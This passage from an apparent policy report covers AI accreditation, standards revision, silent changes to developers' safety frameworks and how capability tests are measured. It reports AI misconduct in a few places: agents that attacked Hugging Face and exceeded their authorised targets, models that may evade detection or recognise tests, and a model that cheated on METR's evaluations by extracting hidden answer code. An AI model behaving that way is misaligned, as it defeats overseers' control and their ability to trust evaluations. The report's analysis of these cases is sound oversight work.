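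Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer medical patients return within 30 days, 22.4% against 23.2%, and this difference met the threshold. Their patients rated them a little lower, at 3.2 stars out of five against 3.4. Hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

Lam and colleagues conclude that private accreditation brought little benefit. Its effect on deaths may be better described as uncertain, because four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions would matter a great deal if accreditation had caused them. Selection also complicates the comparison. Many of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. The researchers adjusted for size, location and patients' illnesses, and expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation because hospitals with more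 money would be more likely to seek it. Such a bias would mean that the true benefit was even smaller than the measured one.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that accreditation will not improve every aspect of care and that studies should measure what it is designed to improve. He cites a count of 170 published analyses of accreditation or certification, 79% of them favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, also gives his view some support. Of its 24 studies of patient outcomes, 15 found a positive effect, five found no effect and none found overall harm.

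Such counts give a weak study the same weight as a strong one, and they can mislead if journals prefer positive results. Several of the favourable mortality studies also compare hospitals that complied well with accreditation standards with those that complied badly. This comparison has the same selection problem, because a hospital that is good at meeting standards is probably good at other things too.

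Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. According to Lam and colleagues, earlier research concentrated on processes of care, many of which The Joint Commission emphasises and checks. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), some of them from The Joint Commission, used such measures in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* and found that accredited hospitals scored marginally better. Accreditation could improve what surveyors check while making little difference to how many patients die.

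*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* follows the same South Korean hospitals over time. After accreditation, fewer patients died within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke. Lasting differences between hospitals can't explain this change, but treatment may also have improved for other reasons during those years.

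*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoids selection more neatly. A hospital cannot choose the week of an unannounced inspection, so patients who arrive that week should resemble those who arrive just before or after. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, the death rate was lower among patients admitted during inspection weeks, then returned to its usual level. Inspection apparently changed how staff behaved, but only while the inspectors were there.

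### Companies that adopted ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is a management system standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers quality. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied what happened in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies after some adopted ISO 9001.

To reduce selection bias, they matched companies by propensity score. They used each company's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard, then compared each adopter with a non-adopter that seemed about equally likely to do so. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. The working-paper version, *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2008), also reports a slight fall in adopters' injury rates, but no fall in total injury costs.

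Matching controls only for characteristics recorded in the data. A company whose managers expect it to close next year is unlikely to spend money on a certificate, and they may expect this before the trouble shows in the accounts. Some of the difference in survival could therefore predate adoption. The injury result is more relevant to safety, but it is modest. A standard that deals directly with risk might have a larger effect, since ISO 9001 is about quality.

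### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The findings on auditor independence carry over best to AI. Under the White House accord, AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat. Almost three in ten readings there were false passes, despite rotation rules and the threat of decertification. Disclosure rules and waiting periods for AI auditors would likewise leave developers paying their auditors. A levy that paid for assigned auditors would be closer to what the experiment tested, especially if an "auditor of auditors" repeated some of their work.

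An AI test is in one respect easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second tester to examine, while a factory's waste water may change between visits. But Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and standard procedures. Without agreed procedures for AI, two honest testers may prompt a model differently and reach different conclusions. A bonus for matching the re-check could then penalize an auditor who found a danger that the second tester missed.

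For honest reports to change conduct, whoever receives them must also act on them. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and about a tenth of the plants in the study had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study began. The White House accord has no penalties, so better auditors might report more accurately on AI developers without changing much of what the developers do.

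The hospital studies also suggest that people may behave well only during the visit. A developer could run its safety checks with unusual care in the month of a yearly audit and then relax. Unannounced checks and continuous monitoring would make this harder, although the factory study found no clear advantage for unannounced visits.

These studies' measures of success would work much less well for AI. Researchers could take several pollution readings at each plant, and Lam and colleagues had millions of admissions in which about one medical patient in ten died. Severe harms from AI should be far rarer, and there are only a few frontier developers. Suppose six developers operate for five years without a catastrophe, and each has the same independent yearly risk, *p*. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^30, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9.5%, so the record would be compatible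 with a yearly risk of nearly one in ten per developer. If only three of the six had accreditation, the same calculation for those three would allow a yearly risk of about 18% each, and nobody could tell from the record whether accreditation had helped.

Studies of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates will face the selection problem too, because the companies that hold them volunteered. Data will also be scarce for some time, because the earliest certificates from ANAB-accredited certifiers do not come up for renewal until 2027.

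An experiment like Gujarat's would be more practical among the businesses that deploy AI, because there are enough of them for random assignment. A certification body with several hundred such clients could assign auditors at random to half of them, let the rest choose their own, and have a separate team re-test a sample of customer-service systems in both groups. The re-tests would show whether assigned auditors reported faults more truthfully. Testing again a year later could show whether the systems gave fewer wrong answers. The study could show whether changing who picks and pays the auditor works for software as it did for factories, but it could not measure the effect on catastrophic misuse.

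## How AI standards have been revised, and how quickly

Auditors can only check a company against the version of a standard currently in force. How far that version lags behind the technology depends on who revises it and by what procedure. ISO publishes its revision procedure in detail but has not yet produced a second edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Frontier developers have revised their own safety frameworks many times, and researchers have compared the versions line by line.

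### From proposal to publication at ISO

On 5 October 2026, a single set of rules replaced the separate ISO and IEC rules. The new rules divide the work on a standard into seven stages (ISO/IEC, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee explores an idea, perhaps about a technology that is still immature | 24 months to become a formal proposal |
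| Proposal | The committee's national members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | A target date that the committee sets |
| Committee | National members comment until they agree on the content | A target date that the committee sets |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National members vote on the final draft | About five months, including publication |
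| Publication | ISO and IEC issue the standard | See above |

The 12 weeks for the enquiry vote come from ISO's list of stage codes, and the five months at the end come from an older ISO planning chart.

A proposal succeeds if two-thirds of the voting members approve it and at least four of them (five in larger committees) promise to supply experts. A committee can ask for an exception if only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, which may well be true of frontier AI.

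Once the members approve a project, it has 36 months to reach the approval stage. The committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months, but if the project misses its deadline, the head office cancels it. A project that used all its time would be published about 41 months after the members approved it, or 53 months with the full extension.

A committee can finish before these limits. Under the earlier rules, a project could take up to 36 months by default, or as little as nine if it went straight from proposal to enquiry, according to Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for people who work on standards. The new rules abolish the separate development tracks and apply one limit to every project. Committees should still aim for the shortest possible time, but the limit does not require them to finish early.

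The time laboratories spend running the same test and comparing their results doesn't count toward the deadline for writing a standard. A standard for managing risk doesn't need this work, but one that set a test for dangerous capabilities probably would. The measurable requirements that AI auditors most lack may therefore take the longest to write.

### Reviews, amendments and the changeover

ISO has until now reviewed each standard at least every five years, so the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 would have been due by the end of 2028. From 1 May 2027, ISO will replace this system with "stability dates" (ISO, 2026). The committee will choose a year for each standard, and before the end of that year it must decide whether to confirm, amend, revise or withdraw the text. The review should consider whether the document has become outdated (JISC/JSA, 2026).

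A committee could use this freedom to set a much shorter period for an AI standard than for a standard on, say, screw threads. It could also choose a distant year and fail to notice that new systems had made the text obsolete.

Committees can act sooner in several ways. An amendment changes part of a standard. It has the same 36-month limit as a new standard, so it saves time only if the change is small and the members agree. A correction is quicker, but it can only fix mistakes in the existing text, so a committee couldn't use it to add a requirement about a danger it had never considered. Committees can also publish a Technical Specification, a document for subjects that aren't ready for a full standard, and ISO's technical management board can tell a committee to publish its latest draft in this form. Auditors could then try a new test while the committee was still arguing about the final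 version, though few companies would pay for an audit against a text that might soon change.

Certified companies get time to adapt after a new edition of a standard is published, which lengthens the revision cycle. When a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, appeared in October 2022, the International Accreditation Forum gave companies until 31 October 2025 to switch. Nobody has had to set such a period for ISO/IEC 42001 yet. If that period were also three years, and the committee had used its full 36 months, the last certified company could switch more than six years after the project began.

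A period this long makes sense if a company has to reorganise its whole management system. It would be hard to justify for one more safety test, which a frontier developer might be able to run within weeks. A standards body could shorten the cycle considerably by setting a separate date for each new requirement, based on how much work it involves.

### Who may comment

At ISO, each country votes through one national member, such as BSI in Britain, so operators have no vote of their own. According to ISO, these members show the draft to the widest possible range of people in their country during the enquiry stage and collect comments. An AI developer or a bank that uses a chatbot can comment this way, and the national member may also nominate a company's employee as an expert.

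The other route is through a "liaison" organisation. Under the new rules, ISO/IEC require these organisations to be non-profit and to have a way of reaching agreement among the people they represent. Some can propose new standards and comment on drafts, and their comments are treated like those of a national member. Others can join a working group and help write the text, though they can't lead it. A single AI developer doesn't qualify, but an industry consortium or a user group could. A user group would be especially useful for deployers, since most are too small to follow a committee's work for three years.

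It is difficult to trace an operator's comment to a change in a standard. Committees normally collect comments in a table and write a response beside each, but the tables circulate only among members. FINRA's rule changes are much easier for outsiders to follow because FINRA summarises and answers comments in its filings.

Comments on a draft are also a limited form of feedback. If a hospital discovers that a chatbot gives wrong doses, the committee can use that finding only after someone turns it into a proposal about a particular clause. As long as ISO/IEC 42001 has no second edition, it contains no changes that certified companies requested after using it.

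### Europe's wait for standards

The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards that had not been written when it became law. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by 30 April 2025. A company that follows a standard the Commission has recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and the work continued into 2026.

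Biometric Update reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, then postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as remote biometric identification from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, other high-risk duties moved to 2 August 2028, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. At least four and a half years will therefore pass between the Commission's request and the date companies must comply.

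The postponement was partly reasonable, because companies and auditors would otherwise have had to guess what the requirements meant. But it also favored companies that had waited over those that had spent money preparing. If companies expect missing standards to delay a law, their representatives on the drafting committees have less reason to hurry.

Europe moved faster on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. The code of practice for these models appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks late, after less than a year of drafting. Companies that sign it must keep a safety framework and assess it at least every twelve months. A company that updates its framework must explain how and why in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers disclose such updates, describes these terms.

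The AI Act sets no interval for reviewing the code itself. It requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a review "as appropriate", especially as new standards emerge. Developers might therefore revise their frameworks every year while the code stays the same.

### Quarterly revision

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, has a quarterly update schedule. This is possible because the company owns the text and doesn't need the votes of dozens of countries. In principle, a new kind of attack on agents could lead to a new requirement within a few months, while ISO members would still be deciding whether to start a revision.

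Frequent revision creates some problems for people who rely on the certificates. A company that passed in January and one that passed in July may have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which edition of the standard was used. A single owner can also miss objections that a committee would have raised, or give in to customers who want an easier audit. A quarterly edition may contain only small edits, so judging whether the schedule keeps requirements current requires checking what each edition added or removed and when auditors began to apply it.

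### How developers change their own frameworks

Zhu compared versions of frontier developers' safety frameworks. The study covers 43 versions from twelve developers, including files that companies replaced without changing the version number. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and noted whether each commitment in the older text had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu also looked for new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company promised, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

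The next step was to compare each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was "announced" if a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment or its general class but not what had happened to it, and "silent" if the account didn't even mention the class. Zhu then calculated two rates:

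Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with a published account of the revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were unannounced and 134 were partially announced. The rate of unannounced changes was therefore 64% on the strict measure, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% on the lenient measure, which excludes them. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

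| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
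| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research became less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 referred to acceleration from 2020–2024 rates and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A tester could have tried to measure whether a model met the old threshold, but would have to decide what the new one means before trying the same.

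Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but without these mixed cases it is still 70%. It leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. The frameworks loosened many promises but also gained many new ones, and the count doesn't measure whether the new ones are as valuable as those that were lost.

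Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the two were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies apparently mentioned the general area of a change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may be most interested in what they added.

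The exact rates depend on difficult judgements about what counts as announced. Zhu was the only human who checked the coding. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and Anthropic's framework is one of those studied. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, 33 of which had changes to classify as announced, partially announced or silent. On those 33, their agreement with Zhu fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. They agreed with Zhu much more often on whether a change was completely silent, so the 30% figure is the more reliable of the two. Counting sections of a framework instead of individual commitments lowers the rates to 49% and 20%.

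Zhu didn't examine why the companies made each change, so the study can't show how often incidents or customer complaints led to a revision, even though developers can get such feedback faster than any standards body.

### Making revisions visible

If a developer weakens a commitment without disclosing the change, an auditor who checks the developer against its current framework will treat the weaker commitment as the normal requirement unless somebody points out the older one. The version number doesn't always reveal the change. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same address or version label, and two of these replacements materially changed commitments. An auditor should therefore keep a dated copy of the text and compare it with the next one.

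California already requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. But the justification can give the general reason for a revision without listing what changed. Zhu's strict rate of silent changes was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but there is no sign in these rates that it reduced silent changes.

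Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would do most of this with little effort. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, the redline marked all five material changes, while someone who read only the written summaries would have missed two of them on the strict measure. However, a redline doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones, so a reader of a long document may overlook a change to the word "will" among hundreds of punctuation corrections. A short list of the material changes alongside the redline would solve this.

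### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most frequently revised framework in Zhu's collection, with nine versions. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months after version 2.2, and did not need approval from any regulator, customer or competitor.

The most important change in version 3.0 was the removal of Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version also separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

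Anthropic explained this removal at length, so Zhu classes it as announced. But Anthropic's account of the revision left 58 of the 86 material changes undisclosed on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for this revision, which was the largest.

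There is a serious argument for dropping a unilateral pause. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, it may lose influence over how the technology develops, and the public may be no safer. The argument would be weaker if every developer adopted it, since each could cite the others' progress as a reason to continue. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added similar provisions. OpenAI's allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, and DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

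Whether or not the decision was right, a slower procedure would have given others a chance to object. An ISO committee would have had to hold a vote of national members before removing such a requirement. The votes and comment periods that delay new safeguards also make existing ones harder to remove.

### How much the frameworks commit to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the content of twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. They are based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

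The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of this improvement would not require new science. On governance, for instance, the combined best practices would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. A developer can appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors without waiting for better model tests.

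Two of the weaknesses directly affect revision. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their frameworks contain little that would alert them to a missing requirement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that promises to avoid "severe" harm without defining "severe" can become more tolerant of risk without changing the text of its framework, and comparing versions would not reveal the shift.

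The low scores need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues looked for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark comes from a proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so a developer might reasonably dispute some of the criteria.

Revisions also make the scores outdated. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0, which changed or added 86 commitments. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score again after each revision. An accreditor that used such scores would have to do the same.

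### How much can change during a revision cycle

The length of the revision cycle matters because AI capability can grow while a standard is being revised. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the cycle lasts *L* months, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) by the time auditors apply the changed text.

We take *D* to be four months, close to a 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute based on the length of tasks that models can complete, though that measure has its own problems.

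| Revision cycle | Possible example | Growth during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | ISO's limit for reaching the approval stage | 512 times |
| 15 months | Nine months of drafting and six of changeover | About 13 times |
| 3 months | A quarterly edition that auditors apply at once | About 1.7 times |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the doubling continues at the same rate, which becomes less certain over longer periods. Adding a three-year changeover to the 36 months would give growth of about 262,000 times, a figure too unreliable to plan around. The assumption matters less for short cycles. If *D* were six months instead of four, growth over a quarter would fall only from 1.7 to 1.4 times, while growth over 36 months would fall from 512 to 64 times.

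The table also describes the text on the day auditors first apply it, when it is most current. A quarterly edition is six months old when the next one replaces it, and by then the measure has grown by about 2.8 times.

The calculation greatly overstates the problem for process requirements. Such a requirement works until one of the assumptions behind it fails, rather than weakening in step with the doubling. For example, a rule that an employee must read the record of everything an agent does may work well when the agent completes 20 tasks a day. At 10,000 tasks a day the employee can't keep up, and the company will either ignore the rule or pretend to follow it. When that happens depends more on how many agents and employees the company has than on the doubling time.

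For a requirement that names a particular test or threshold, the calculation can instead understate how often revision is needed. If today's models fall just short of being able to help someone make a biological weapon, growth of 1.7 times might be enough to give the models that ability, and a quarterly revision would come too late.

These differences support Brundage and colleagues' proposal to separate lasting goals from practices that change with the technology. Anthropic's rewrite suggests a further rule, that a quick procedure for changing practices should never be enough to remove a safeguard. For example, a small technical group could add a test for escaping agents within weeks, but dropping the requirement to run such a test would need a full vote and a published list of changes.

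## What accreditors can measure in an AI developer

Revising a safety test quickly is worthwhile only if the test measures something useful. An accreditor setting a pass mark for AI developers must choose what to measure, how to measure it and which result is good enough. Developers and evaluators publish a lot of data on what models can do, but much less that would let an outsider compare how safely two companies work.

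### Capability, safeguards and safety record

A capability measure records what a model can do, such as find a flaw in a company's software. A safeguard measure records how well the developer's protections hold when someone tries to misuse that ability. A safety record counts what went wrong once the model was in use. A developer could do well on safeguards and still have a poor safety record if its customers found a use that nobody had tested.

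| Kind of measure | Example | What people agree on | What they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on a named benchmark | The benchmark's owner defines the tasks and the scoring | The software around the model, and the score that counts as dangerous |
| Safeguard | Share of attacks that succeed | The general form of the fraction | Which attacks, how many tries, and who judges success |
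| Safety record | Serious incidents per year | Very little | What counts as an incident, and what to divide by |

Safeguard measures look simpler than they are. The usual one is the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = attempts that obtain forbidden help ÷ all attempts

A model's measured attack success rate depends on how many tries the tester allows. Suppose 5% of single requests get past a model's refusals. If a tester allows ten independent tries at each forbidden task and counts the attack as successful if any try works, the rate becomes 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chouldechova and others showing that comparisons of attack success rates often rest on mismatched or weak measurements.

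Safety records are harder still to measure, because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear scram rate. An accreditor could divide incidents by users, hours of agent work or models released, and each choice would favour a different company. A raw count would also penalise a developer that monitors its agents closely, because closer monitoring finds more incidents.

Even a very good test result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, because models might have learned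 to evade detection. Astra may have scored 0% because it respects its limits or because it recognised the test, so an accreditor would also want results from a test that OpenAI did not write.

### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known capability measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The usual statistical model can be written as:

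Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half), and *b* describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

METR's chart shows both of these horizons, but an accreditor might need another. A bank that wants an agent to prepare its accounts may need it to succeed 99% of the time. A criminal can often try again, and a model that succeeds at an attack one time in five has about a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. A rule against misuse might therefore have to be based on a 20% horizon.

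In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
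|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

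Suppose a standard required extra protection for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. Sol would avoid the requirement under METR's standard method but face it under either alternative. METR's method is sensible for measuring legitimate work, but for a safety trigger, breaking into the test to steal the answer is itself evidence of a worrying skill. The standard would have to specify in advance how to score such attempts, because a developer that already knew its results would strongly prefer the method that let it avoid the requirement.

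The growth rate of horizons is better established than their length. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The second figure had been 109 days before METR changed its set of tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Published doubling times range from about three months to more than six, depending mainly on the period measured.

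In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures in November to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

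This is inconvenient for accreditation because a pass mark depends on a model's time horizon, not on how fast horizons are growing. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% to 214 minutes, which implies an earlier estimate of about 138 minutes. The same model would have been below a three-hour limit on the old tasks and above it on the new ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also warned that results depend more on such choices as models come close to completing all the tasks.

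Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a standard's requirements tightened after every doubling, they would tighten by the same amount in both cases.

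Benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work because benchmark builders favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks and 46% of its two-to-four-hour ones, up from 23% in March. Those rates suggest that the agents' success rate falls to 50% at a task length of no more than a few hours, well below even the lowest of METR's estimates for Sol. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI chose and scored its own tasks, but the gap is large enough that an accreditor shouldn't assume a benchmark horizon applies in the workplace.

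*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's capability measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Such tasks resemble research more closely, but someone has to judge how good the answers are, so an accreditor would need to know whether two judges agree.

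### One model with two scores

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that shows a model each task and passes on its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

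ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The run with the higher score cost about $19,000, while the other cost about $26,000.

The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none". With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, and it scored higher at "none" than at "low". If an accreditation standard named only the benchmark and the pass mark, the result would therefore depend mostly on the unspecified harness and reasoning setting.

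*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect with the older Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI argues that these settings match the way people use its products. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies fairly.

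Both arguments are reasonable, and an accreditor may need both scores. The common harness is fairer for ranking developers. To decide whether a model is dangerous, the accreditor should use the strongest setup that a user could realistically build. Even that result is only a minimum, because someone may build a better setup later. ARC Prize now labels and reports both scores. Labels matter because news outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did this too. The comparison made Astra's score about thirteen times Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times.

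### Tests that models outgrow and tests with faults

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, saturated within 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025 and that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026.

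The two scores come from different sets of problems. The first set had 50, and the corrected version that Epoch AI issued in June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty, and models had answered every faulty problem correctly but been marked wrong, the score at launch should have been about 47% instead of 5%. Even on this extreme assumption, more than half of the rise came from better models. But a company that had failed a certification test using the original set in 2025 would have had good grounds to appeal.

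Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks (27.6% of the total). At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

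OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so the same error rate may not apply to the rest. Still, the audit implies that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. A model that solved every task correctly could therefore score as low as 84% and miss a pass mark of 90%, while a model that remembered the expected answers could reach it.

An accreditor also can't solve the problem by combining many tests into one ranking. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such an index may be a good guide to which model is more capable, but an accreditor can't use it to judge which company handles its model more carefully.

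### One requirement written three ways

Suppose a standards body is worried about models that could break into hospital networks. It has a benchmark of 100 simulated break-ins, and the best current model completes 30 of them. The body could require a fixed score, a safeguard that applies once a model has a certain capability, or a process that developers must follow.

| Form | Requirement | Best model completes 30 | New models complete 98 |
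|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | A developer must not release a model that completes more than 50 break-ins. | Every model passes | Every new frontier model fails |
| Triggered safeguard | If a model completes more than 50, the developer must vet customers for advanced cyber work, and outside testers must obtain forbidden help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. | The safeguard is not yet compulsory | The safeguard applies to every new frontier model |
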